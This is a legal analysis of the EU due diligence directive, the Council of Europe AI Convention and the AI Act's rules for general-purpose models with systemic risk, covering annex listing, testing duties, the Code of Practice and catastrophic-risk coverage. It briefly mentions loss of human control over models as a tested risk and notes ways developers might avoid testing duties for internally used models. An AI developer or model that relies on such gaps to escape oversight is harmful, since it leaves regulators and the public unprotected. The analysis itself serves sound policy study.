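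A narrower law has a better chance of being allowed. Member states may adopt rules that are more specific in their aim or field, including rules for "specific products, services or situations". The 2026 preamble says this freedom matters for "emerging specific risks for which due diligence obligations might be important", which describes advanced AI well. But it also rules out national due diligence laws for "an entire sector". A law on testing the most capable AI models before release might therefore be allowed, but a due diligence law for the whole technology industry would not be. The Dutch law on child labour, which Parliament cited in 2021, is an example of due diligence for a single type of harm.

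Such a national law could also cover developers too small to fall under the directive, because Article 4 does not tie more specific rules to the directive's size thresholds. But it would have to be compatible with the AI Act's EU-wide rules.

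## Whether the treaty contains a right that a company can abuse

If the EU added the AI Convention to the annex's list of human rights treaties, companies would have to look for abuses of the human rights in it, but the convention contains very few. Almost every article requires governments to take measures, and few mention a particular right that people hold. Listing it would probably only help courts and supervisory authorities interpret rights the annex already covers. To give companies a new duty, the legislature would have to write one, as it did with several environmental treaties. These conclusions are inferences from the texts, because companies do not yet have to comply with the directive and no court appears to have interpreted this part of it.

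### The test in Article 3(1)(c)

Under Article 3(1)(c) of the European Union's directive, harm to people counts as an adverse human rights impact if it results from the abuse of one of the 16 rights and prohibitions in Section 1 of Part I, such as the right to life. If a company abuses some other right, the harm counts only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is it a human right that a treaty in Section 2 enshrines?
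2. Can a company or other legal entity abuse it?
3. Does the abuse directly impair a legal interest that the listed treaties protect?
4. Could the company reasonably have foreseen the risk to that right, given its business, its sector and the place where it operates?

Bueno, Bernaz and colleagues (2024), in *The EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)*, give freedom of expression as an example of a right that companies must consider on these conditions. It is not one of the 16 items, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees it to everyone. If an online platform deleted the accounts of people who criticised its new data centre, the harm would count, because the platform itself would have silenced speech that the covenant protects and could easily have foreseen the effect.

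The second condition excludes rights that only a government can violate, such as the right to have a higher court review a criminal conviction. The Council of the EU had proposed a longer version, which said that states and their authorities did not count as entities for this purpose. Amnesty International quoted this wording in 2023 and urged negotiators to remove the Council's conditions from the definition, but they kept this one in a shorter form.

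The word "abuse" is also a difficulty. According to recital 32 in the Council of the European Union's final text of the directive, the word should mean what it means in international human rights law. Bueno and colleagues warn that the term suggests a state breaking its duty, which could make it harder to show that a company has abused a right.

That problem is worse for the AI Convention than for the covenants. The covenant on civil and political rights binds only governments, but it describes what may not be done to people. For example, no one may suffer arbitrary interference with their privacy, and a company can interfere with someone's privacy. Most articles of the AI Convention instead require each party to "adopt or maintain measures". Only a government can adopt those measures, so a company cannot breach these articles by failing to do so.

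### Paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report

The main obstacle to finding a new right in the treaty is paragraph 13 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, according to which no provision "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The treaty's binding duties are meant to help parties apply their existing human rights obligations to AI. The drafters made the same point in their comments on Article 5, Chapter III and Article 17.

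Although the Explanatory Report is not authoritative, Stoyanova considers that courts can treat it as part of the treaty's context or as a supplementary means of interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Courts use supplementary means mainly to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. Paragraph 13 would confirm what the treaty's wording already suggests, so a court would probably give it considerable weight. If an article had clearly granted people a right, paragraph 13 could not have taken it away.

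Paragraph 13 still leaves open the possibility that the AI Convention enshrines an existing right by restating it. The directive requires that a listed treaty enshrine a right, and a treaty can do this without creating the right. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects a child's right to life, which the covenant on civil and political rights had already guaranteed. A restatement in the AI Convention could add to companies' duties only if none of the treaties already listed contains the right.

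### The treaty's articles under the test

The table applies the test to the main articles of the treaty, using the text the European Commission attached to its 2025 proposal. The last column shows the closest rights in the annex or in the treaties the annex lists.

| Article | What a party must do | Does it contain a right that a company can abuse? | Closest right already covered |
|---|---|---|---|
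| 4. Human rights | Keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations | No, it refers to rights in other laws | All rights in the listed treaties |
| 5. Democracy and rule of law | Seek to protect institutions, public debate and the free forming of opinions | Not in paragraph 1, doubtful in paragraph 2 | Freedom of opinion and expression, right to vote |
| 7. Dignity and autonomy | Respect both in AI activities | Doubtful, as it states values | Ban on degrading treatment, privacy |
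| 8. Transparency and oversight | Have suitable requirements in place | No | Freedom to seek and receive information |
| 10. Equality | Seek to ensure respect for equality and existing bans on discrimination | Possibly, but the right comes from other law | Equal treatment at work, equality before the law |
| 11. Privacy | Protect privacy rights and personal data | Yes | Privacy |
| 12. Reliability | Promote reliable AI systems | No | Life, health, safe working conditions |
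| 14. Remedies | Ensure remedies, documentation and a way to complain | Disputed | Right to a remedy |
| 15. Safeguards | Ensure procedural guarantees and seek to ensure notice of AI | Disputed | Right to a remedy |
| 16. Risk management | Have measures to assess and reduce risks | No | Life, health and any other right at risk |

Article 4 uses the word "enshrined", as the directive's test does, but it refers to human rights "as enshrined in applicable international law" and in each party's domestic law, so it does not itself contain the rights. The Explanatory Report lists 25 instruments that may be relevant, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN convention on disability. If listing the AI Convention in the annex brought in all of them, a company could have wider duties towards a person harmed by software than towards one harmed in the same way by a manager. The legislature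 left most of these instruments out of the annex, and a court is unlikely to add them through Article 4.

Stoyanova also finds that Article 4 does not make existing rights more specific. A 2020 feasibility study for the Council of Europe had expressed hope that the treaty would do so. The treaty could, for instance, have specified that the right to a fair trial includes a right to challenge evidence obtained with the help of AI.

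The first paragraph of Article 5 protects institutions, whereas the directive requires an impact on people resulting from the abuse of a human right. A system that corrupted a parliament's voting records would damage democracy, but the directive would cover this only if it also abused someone's rights. The second paragraph is closer to what the directive requires, because it mentions people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. However, the covenant already protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and the drafters did not intend Article 5 to change existing standards on freedom of expression.

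Article 7, on dignity and autonomy, is harder to classify. A company can manipulate people, and the drafters considered AI's capacity for manipulation. But they described dignity as the basis of human rights, and a court would have to derive a specific right from it. The feasibility study had suggested that people should in principle be able to refuse to deal with an AI system in matters that significantly affect their lives, but according to Stoyanova, the Explanatory Report does not go that far.

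Articles 8, 12 and 16 do not meet the first condition because they set out how governments should manage the technology. For example, a patient has an interest in reliable medical software, but Article 12 only requires governments to promote reliability "as appropriate". This is the most important result for catastrophic risk because Articles 12 and 16 contain the treaty's main provisions on safety and testing. The directive already covers the rights at stake. The right to life is the first item in its annex, and the general right to health is in the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, so a company must consider the right to health if the other conditions are met.

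The annex's own item on equal treatment covers only employment, but the covenant on civil and political rights also contains a general guarantee of equality and protection against discrimination, so Article 10 does not clearly fill a gap. It is debatable whether a company can abuse the covenant's guarantee. Article 10 does not settle the matter, because it requires respect for equality only "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". Its second paragraph goes further and aims to overcome structural and historical inequalities, but this is a task for governments, and it would be hard to say when a single company had abused it.

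Article 11 is the strongest candidate because it mentions the "privacy rights of individuals and their personal data". A company can abuse these rights directly, and it can usually foresee the risk. But the annex already prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, so listing the treaty could only add data protection that goes beyond privacy. Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant because it relies on an outdated public record of their qualifications. The company has used inaccurate personal data without exposing anything private. Listing the treaty might make it easier to treat this as an abuse.

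### Would the listing be legally empty?

On the strictest reading, listing the treaty in the annex would have no legal effect, because the treaty creates no new rights and mostly refers to rights found elsewhere. The drafting history supports this. Stoyanova shows that the first two drafts gave "AI subjects" specific rights, including access to records, human review and knowing when they were dealing with an AI system. Most of these rights disappeared in the July 2023 draft, which still provided that "any person has the right to know" about the AI system. The final Article 15 only requires parties to "seek to ensure" that people are notified.

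The choice of a framework convention also suggests that the treaty does not itself give rights to people. The feasibility study distinguished a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves governments considerable discretion, from an ordinary convention, which can give people rights. For example, the Council of Europe's amended data protection convention, which is an ordinary convention, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if a machine made it alone and their views were not considered.

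Supporters of a listing could object that the legislature must have a reason for adding a treaty to a law. The Court of Justice generally prefers an interpretation that gives a provision some practical effect. The legislature also planned to add the ILO's Convention No 187, which consists mostly of duties to have a national policy, system and programme on safety at work. It presumably thought listing such a treaty would serve a purpose.

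This objection shows that a treaty about government policy can belong on the list, but not that the policy becomes a right against companies. The annex already protects safe and healthy working conditions, and Convention No 187 would be useful mainly because it would help explain what they require. The AI Convention could have a similar use.

### A guide to rights already in the annex

The directive ties the rights in Section 1 to the treaties in Section 2. Once the AI Convention is listed there, a court or supervisory authority could therefore use it to interpret the existing rights in cases involving AI.

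A logistics company that uses AI to control robots in its warehouses must already look for risks to safe working conditions. The Explanatory Report's comments on Article 15 suggest what to check, at least where a system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, respond to its human operator, and have a supervisor with the necessary training and authority. The comments on Article 12 call for AI systems that are "secure and safe by design", and those on Article 16 mention giving independent auditors access. An authority could ask whether the company had considered these points, even though none of them is a separate right.

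Stoyanova argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights already uses other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, that court had not decided a case about harm from an AI system. Its closest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition, so courts had little direct guidance.

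The treaty could also affect what a company is expected to have foreseen. A developer might argue that it could not have predicted a particular danger to people's health. If the annex listed a treaty that calls for testing before first use and monitoring afterwards, a developer that had run no tests would find this harder to argue. The argument might still succeed if a careful test would have missed the danger. The drafters acknowledged that AI brings challenges they could not yet foresee.

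An opponent could reply that none of this requires a listing. Once the treaty is in force, EU courts will have to interpret EU legislation consistently with it as far as possible, because the EU is a party. Each item in Section 1 also cites the treaty articles that guide its interpretation, and no item would cite the AI Convention unless the EU added a reference.

The opponent is largely right about courts. A listing would matter more to companies and supervisory authorities, which work from the annex and might otherwise overlook the treaty until a dispute reached a court. The directive also refers to Section 2 as a whole, which gives them a reason to consult the treaty even if the item in question does not mention it.

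The treaty is also vague. Its drafters expected existing human rights law to supply the detail for its principles, but Stoyanova doubts that that law is specific enough on AI. A court could end up using one general text to interpret another. The practical examples in the Explanatory Report would help, but they are not binding.

Even so, this is the most convincing of the three readings. It is compatible with paragraph 13 and gives the listing a modest purpose.

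### Procedural guarantees as rights

A more ambitious argument relies on Articles 14 and 15. Under Article 14, people must have an effective way to complain and enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. Article 15 requires each party to ensure that "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" are available to people if a system significantly affects their human rights. These provisions are much closer to individual rights than the rest of the treaty is, and the Explanatory Report refers to "specific new obligations" in discussing them.

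A delivery company might use AI to suspend couriers and refuse to tell them why. The suspension might already affect their right to fair conditions of work. If the guarantees in Articles 14 and 15 were protected rights, the refusal to explain would be an abuse even if the suspension was justified. The company would have withheld the information directly, and it could easily have foreseen that the couriers would need it in order to complain.

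The wording of the articles makes it hard to accept that the treaty contains a right that a company can abuse. Article 15 grants guarantees only "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", and the Explanatory Report describes the article's purpose as keeping existing guarantees effective when AI is involved. Article 14 places its new obligations on governments. A government's duty to let couriers complain to an authority does not automatically give couriers a right to an explanation from their company.

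The articles also apply only to significant effects on human rights, and each party decides what is significant. Stoyanova criticises this threshold because human rights law generally requires remedies for minor interferences too. Companies could not use the threshold to weaken existing rights, since Article 21 of the treaty preserves them, but it would make any new right narrower than the ordinary right to a remedy.

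Supporters could rely on Article 22, which allows a party to grant wider protection than the treaty requires. The EU could therefore give people these guarantees as rights against companies. But it would have to do so clearly, especially because authorities could fine companies that failed to respect them. Adding the treaty's name to a list would probably not be clear enough.

### How the annex turns state duties into company duties

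The environmental part of the annex is drafted more clearly. Many of the treaties it cites are addressed to governments, as the AI Convention is, but the legislature restated their provisions as prohibitions and obligations for companies.

| Treaty provision | Duty of governments | Rule for companies in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Minamata Convention on Mercury, Article 4(1) | Take measures to stop the manufacture and trade of certain mercury products | Do not make, import or export these products |
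| Convention on Biological Diversity, Article 10(b) | Adopt measures on the use of biological resources to limit harm to biodiversity | Avoid or minimise harm to biodiversity |
| Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, Article 4(1) | Promote conservation by establishing nature reserves | Avoid or minimise harm to wetlands |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 210 | Adopt laws against pollution by dumping | Prevent, reduce and control such pollution |

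In each case, the legislature left out the government and described what a company must do or avoid, then cited the treaty article as a guide to interpretation. Article 3(1)(b) of the directive defines an adverse environmental impact by reference to these rewritten rules, so a company does not have to work out which treaty duties apply to it. The environmental part of the annex also has no general clause covering other rules in the treaties.

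The wetlands rule shows that the legislature was willing to depart considerably from the treaty article it cited while still serving the treaty's purpose. A company cannot be expected to establish a country's nature reserves, but it can avoid draining a marsh to build a factory.

This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's 2024 FAQ on the directive, according to which the environmental treaties were selected for precise obligations that companies could implement without further government measures. The mercury ban roughly meets that criterion, but the provisions on wetlands and dumping do not. Opponents could use the criterion against the AI Convention, since nearly all of its articles require government measures. Supporters could answer that the legislature did not apply the criterion strictly.

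The human rights part contains a similar example. The ILO's Convention No 111 requires countries to pursue a national policy on equality at work. The legislature listed the convention but also wrote a separate prohibition of unequal treatment in employment, which gives companies a rule they can follow.

Rewriting a right can also change its meaning. Bueno and colleagues point out that the annex frames some rights, such as those to food and health, in new ways that do not reflect the international standard. A company might therefore follow the annex and still fall short of that standard.

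### Article 16 rewritten for companies

Article 16(2)(g) of the AI Convention would be a good provision to rewrite in this way. It states that governments' risk management measures must, where appropriate, require testing of AI systems before they first become available and when they change significantly. Modelled on the mercury ban, a rule for companies might read:

> The prohibition of making an artificial intelligence system available for first use, or putting a significantly modified version into use, without first testing it for serious risks to human life and health, interpreted in line with Article 16(2), point (g), of the AI Convention and applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction.

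This rule is an illustration, and the final version would also need to cite the covenants to fit the directive's definition of a human rights impact. The rule is narrower than a general ban on harm from inadequately tested AI. A supervisory authority could check compliance by asking for the test records, without having to show that a missing test had already led to an injury.

Legislators would still have to make several choices that the treaty leaves to governments, including which systems require testing. The sample text would cover a spelling checker as well as a model that can design proteins. The mercury convention avoids this problem by listing the banned products in an annex. The AI Convention has no such list, so legislators would have to write one, set a threshold or borrow a category from the AI Act.

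They would also need a standard for the tests. Otherwise, a company could ask a model three harmless questions and claim to have complied. The standard might specify which dangers to test for, how hard testers must try to bypass the model's safeguards, and whether anyone outside the company must check the results. It should also cover what happens after a bad result, since the sample text requires a test but does not forbid releasing a system that fails it.

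The words "available for first use" might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. If legislators wanted developers to test such models too, they would have to extend the rule to internal use and decide whether testing must begin before training is complete.

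## What the AI Act already requires

The EU has undertaken to apply the AI Convention to companies mainly through the AI Act, so adding the treaty to the annex would matter only where the Act leaves a gap. The Act already requires developers of the most capable AI models, whatever their size, to test for large-scale risks and reduce them. The due diligence directive does more for the people at risk because it provides for remediation, consultation and complaints, which the Act's rules on these models barely mention.

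### Which models have systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act's strictest rules for such models apply only to those with "systemic risk". The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

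Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out two ways a model can enter this category. Technical tools and benchmarks may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the European Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act.

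A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, the developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk.

These duties do not depend on turnover or staff numbers. An independent developer with 800 employees, which the directive would not normally cover, has the same duties as Google if it puts such a model on the EU market.

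### What their developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
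- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including those from the model's development as well as its sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties resemble the risk management in Article 16 of the treaty, but the Act places them directly on companies.

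For catastrophic risk, the first two duties matter most, because incident reports usually come after something has gone wrong. The Act's general definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only events that lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A test in which a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen would not meet that definition, but the developer would still have to deal with the risk it revealed.

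### Models that only the developer uses

The treaty leaves unclear whether a powerful model that only its developer's staff can use is exempt as research. The AI Act is somewhat clearer. Its duties normally begin when a company first supplies a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

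"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. A developer that gave its Paris staff a coding assistant based on an unreleased model would therefore seem to have all four duties.

A company has two likely ways to avoid these requirements. The Act's definition of "putting into service" covers own use "in the Union", so a company that kept the assistant within its San Francisco office could say it had not put anything into service there. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer using a model only to help design its successor could try to rely on this exemption. The Commission would probably resist, but its view rests on a recital, and a recital cannot override the Act's articles.

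### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is meant for developers of models with systemic risk.

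Under the safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and what level it will accept. It then identifies the risks of a particular model, tests for them, and compares the results with its limits. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

Signatories must always examine four risks:

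- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The chapter normally requires testing by independent outside evaluators as well as by the developer. It also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

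The AI Act's requirements on catastrophic risk are far more precise than anything in the AI Convention or the directive. Their main weakness is that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, although the AI Office can question them.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission by other adequate means that they meet them.

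### Enforcement and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in 2026 for models released after that date and in 2027 for older ones. The Commission has therefore been able to act on the newer models since 2 August 2026, while developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

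The Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation of a model. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the same as under the directive.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment delayed many rules for AI systems but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the fines for model developers.

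| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Main rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Main rules apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 |
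| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support it but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | New bans on AI systems that generate them, with conditions, from 2 December 2026 |
| Codes of practice | The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate but can no longer approve it by a binding act |
| AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model | The AI Office becomes the sole supervisor, with some exceptions |

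The last change gives the AI Office considerable power over products such as chatbots. The Office can enter business premises, copy data, order a company to explain its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also act on complaints from the public.

The delays could leave a gap in how the EU applies the treaty. If the AI Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest possible date, the EU would be bound for eight months before the Act's main rules on high-risk uses applied. Those rules deal with risk management, human oversight and documentation, which the treaty also covers. EU law on data protection and discrimination would fill part of the gap, and the Act's duties for models with systemic risk would already apply.

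### If both laws apply to one company

A large AI developer could fall under both the AI Act and the directive. If the directive conflicts with another EU law that pursues the same objectives and contains "more extensive or more specific obligations", the other law prevails to the extent of the conflict under Article 1(3) of the directive.

A developer might argue that the AI Act displaces the directive wherever AI is involved. Some of the conditions for this are fairly easy to meet. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which overlaps with the directive's purpose, though the Act also promotes the use of AI. Article 55 of the Act is also more specific than the directive about testing models.

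The argument probably fails because the two laws seldom conflict. In *Wind Tre* (2018), the Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule in the EU directive on unfair commercial practices. It held that two laws conflict only if they impose incompatible obligations, not merely different ones. A developer can test its model under the AI Act and compensate victims under the directive, so on this approach it would have to do both.

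The directive and the AI Act are more likely to conflict over priorities. The directive lets companies put off dealing with less severe harms, but Article 55 does not. A developer could not use its work on forced labour at a supplier as a reason to postpone work on a systemic risk.

A developer would probably use the same tests for both laws. A supervisory authority under the directive would have little reason to demand a second evaluation of a model that the AI Office had already examined, unless the first evaluation left out a harm listed in the annex.

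The directive could also count as one of the other EU laws that help implement the treaty, although the decision to conclude the treaty does not name it. In the decision's recitals, the Council of the European Union describes the AI Act as the "main" implementing law and includes among the others those that aim to implement rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The directive protects several of these rights, including privacy and fair working conditions. Counting it as an implementing law would not give companies new duties.

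### The two regimes compared

The table compares the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk with the directive as amended in 2026.

| | AI Act | Due diligence directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of these models, whatever their size | The largest companies in any industry, and some franchising and licensing groups |
| What triggers a duty | The model's capabilities, once it is on the EU market or in service | A possible or actual harm that falls under the annex |
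| Where the harm occurs | Systemic risks "at Union level" | Anywhere in the world |
| Remediation | No duty to victims | Required if the company caused the harm, alone or jointly |
| Stakeholders | No duty to consult them | Consultation at several stages |
| Complaints to the company | No procedure required | Formal complaints and anonymous or confidential notifications |
| Complaints to authorities | A specific right for companies that build on the model | Open to anyone with objective reasons |
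| Civil claims | No rules on compensation | Full compensation where national law makes the company liable |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Companies must comply | Since 2 August 2025, or by 2 August 2027 for older models | From 26 July 2029 |

The AI Act is better suited than the due diligence directive to finding dangerous capabilities, because its duties concern the model itself, its supervisor specialises in AI, and it already applies. Under the directive, a national authority that mostly dealt with factories and mines might have to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly.

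The directive offers more than the AI Act once someone has been harmed, because it provides for remediation. This means restoring people as nearly as possible to the situation they would have been in without the harm, for example through compensation. Under the AI Act, a developer can be fined and ordered to fix its model without paying the victims anything. Victims may have a claim under other laws, such as the EU's rules on defective products, whose 2024 revision covers software.

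The directive also gives people more say. When a company assesses harms, plans how to prevent them or decides on remediation, it must consult those whose rights or interests its products could directly affect. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could not consult them all, but the directive requires companies to consult experts if effective engagement is not reasonably possible.

The complaints procedure could be even more useful. Affected people and trade unions can complain to the company, and if a complaint is well-founded, the company must treat the harm as one it has identified and take appropriate measures. Complainants can ask to meet company representatives about a severe harm. Civil society groups can complain in their own name only about environmental harm, so a group worried about a dangerous model would have to complain on behalf of affected people or submit a notification,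 which gives it fewer rights than a complaint.

Such a group could also take its concerns to a supervisory authority, which must assess them and explain the result. If the authority did nothing, a person or group with a legitimate interest under national law could ask a court to review that failure. The AI Act allows anyone to complain to a national market surveillance authority, but the AI Office enforces the duties on models. The Act gives companies that build on a model a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, but it does not give members of the public that right, or a right to have a court review the AI Office's failure to act.

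The directive also requires a covered developer to consider harm to workers at a firm that labels its training data, which Article 55 does not address. It could even affect developers too small to fall under it. If a large carmaker built a small developer's model into its vehicles, the developer would be a supplier in the carmaker's chain of activities. The carmaker might then have to examine how the model was developed and seek contractual assurances from the developer. Under the 2026 amendment, however, companies may request information from partners with fewer than 5,000 employees only if they cannot reasonably obtain it by other means. Documents the developer had prepared under the AI Act might provide enough information.

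Finally, the directive has no exemption for research. It covers a company's own operations, including training and testing unreleased models. A covered developer would therefore have to consider harm from such a model even if only its San Francisco staff used it, provided the harm fell under the annex.

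## What a listing would add on catastrophic risk

Listing the AI Convention in the annex would probably do little about catastrophic risk. The annex already protects the right to life, which is at stake in most catastrophes, and the treaty has no rules specifically for the most dangerous AI systems. A listing would help most with harm to elections and other democratic processes. It would not fix the directive's main weaknesses. The directive covers only the largest developers and does not clearly make them responsible for what customers do with their models. These are inferences from the legal texts.

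### What the treaty offers

The treaty does not mention catastrophic harm, although its drafters knew of the subject. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political statements that inspired the negotiations. In that November 2023 declaration, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

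The treaty comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk in its preamble, which includes the aim to "encourage the consideration of the wider risks and impacts" of AI, including those to human health and the environment. A court can use a preamble to interpret a treaty, but this one creates no duty. It encourages governments to consider these risks without requiring them to reduce them.

Article 12 deals only with reliability. The phrase "secure and safe by design" comes from the Explanatory Report and means developers should treat safety as a core requirement throughout a system's life. The Explanatory Report also recommends assurance schemes, which check and certify systems, for "more open-ended risks" where rules alone give too little guidance. Such schemes suit catastrophic risk because nobody can list in advance every way a very capable model might cause a disaster.

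Article 16 requires governments' risk management measures to take account of the severity and probability of harm, and the Explanatory Report adds duration and reversibility. Mass death is as severe and irreversible as a harm can be, but neither text explains how to weigh these factors against a low probability. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a pandemic that killed ten million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, which would be intolerable for any consumer product. A government could act on that average or set the risk aside as improbable, and in either case say that it had taken account of severity and probability.

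Under Article 16(4), each party must assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. According to the Explanatory Report, a party should consider either only for a use that poses an unacceptable risk. It might first examine whether other measures would reduce the risk, and it should review any ban so that the ban can later be lifted. A ban on using AI to design pathogens would fit this provision. A pause in training models above a certain size would fit less well, because the provision covers uses of AI and training a model is not obviously a use. The duty falls on governments, so listing the treaty would not require a company to consider whether to stop.

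The treaty omits much of what safety researchers and regulators now discuss. It has no threshold of capability or computing power above which stricter rules apply, no list of dangerous capabilities and no level of risk at which a developer must halt. It calls for testing before a system's first use and risk management throughout the system's life, but it has no specific duty before training. The parties could fill these gaps later, because the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

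### How HUDERIA treats very large harms

The Council of Europe has also developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI risks, from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out the method with questions and examples. HUDERIA is not binding, and governments and companies may use all, part or none of it. The Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty. Adding the treaty to the annex would not change either point, but a supervisory authority that wanted a standard for judging a company's work on AI might well use HUDERIA.

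The method has four elements:

1. Assessors study the system and its context, and decide whether it needs closer examination or should not go ahead at all.
2. Where appropriate, they consult the people it could affect.
3. They assess each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability.
4. They plan how to avoid or reduce the harm, and how to put right what they cannot prevent.

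A HUDERIA assessment can cover very large harms. Its questions address malicious misuse, systems repurposed for more dangerous tasks, and systems that act with little human control. Assessors should also consider effects on future people and harm caused by several systems together. HUDERIA puts avoiding harm ahead of compensating for it, which is the only sensible order when people might die, because the dead cannot be compensated.

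But HUDERIA has no category for catastrophic harm, and its examples are far milder, including a surgical robot, a tool that screens job applicants and a digital identity platform for more than 50 million people. The guidance on combining the four variables draws attention to human rights effects that are grave for a few people or slight for many. It does not mention effects that are grave for many, so a company that built its scoring system from that guidance alone would have no category for a pandemic. The drafters may have thought such effects too obvious to mention.

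A more serious problem is that the first element lets assessors skip the rest of the process if the harms they have found are "insignificant or unlikely". Catastrophes usually are unlikely, so assessors could dismiss the 1 in 10,000 pandemic before estimating how many people it might kill. HUDERIA leaves the choice of method to its users, so a careful company could decide that any risk of mass death requires a full assessment, but a company could also follow the guidance without considering how many people might die.

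The directive has a similar weakness. The European Union's consolidated text requires companies to examine in depth the areas where harm is "most likely to occur and most severe". If both conditions must hold, companies would not have to examine an improbable disaster in depth. The better reading is that companies must weigh likelihood and severity together, because the directive elsewhere bases priorities on both and requires measures that match both. Listing the AI Convention would slightly support that reading, since nothing in its Article 16 depends on a high probability of harm.

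### Which AI developers the directive would reach

The directive's tests concern size, and they differ for companies formed inside and outside the EU. The table applies them to five developers.

| Developer | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, the parent of Google | Turnover above EUR 1.5 billion in the EU | Covered |
| Microsoft | The same | Covered |
| OpenAI | The same | Probably covered |
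| Anthropic | The same | Probably covered |
| Mistral AI | More than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above EUR 1.5 billion | Not covered unless it grows several times over |

Alphabet and Microsoft are far above the threshold. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 shows revenue of about USD 102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Microsoft reported about USD 137 billion from outside the United States in its financial year 2025. Neither figure is for the EU alone, but each company would meet the threshold even if only 2% of that revenue came from the EU. As the ultimate parent company, Alphabet would also have to consider the operations of its subsidiaries, including the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in London.

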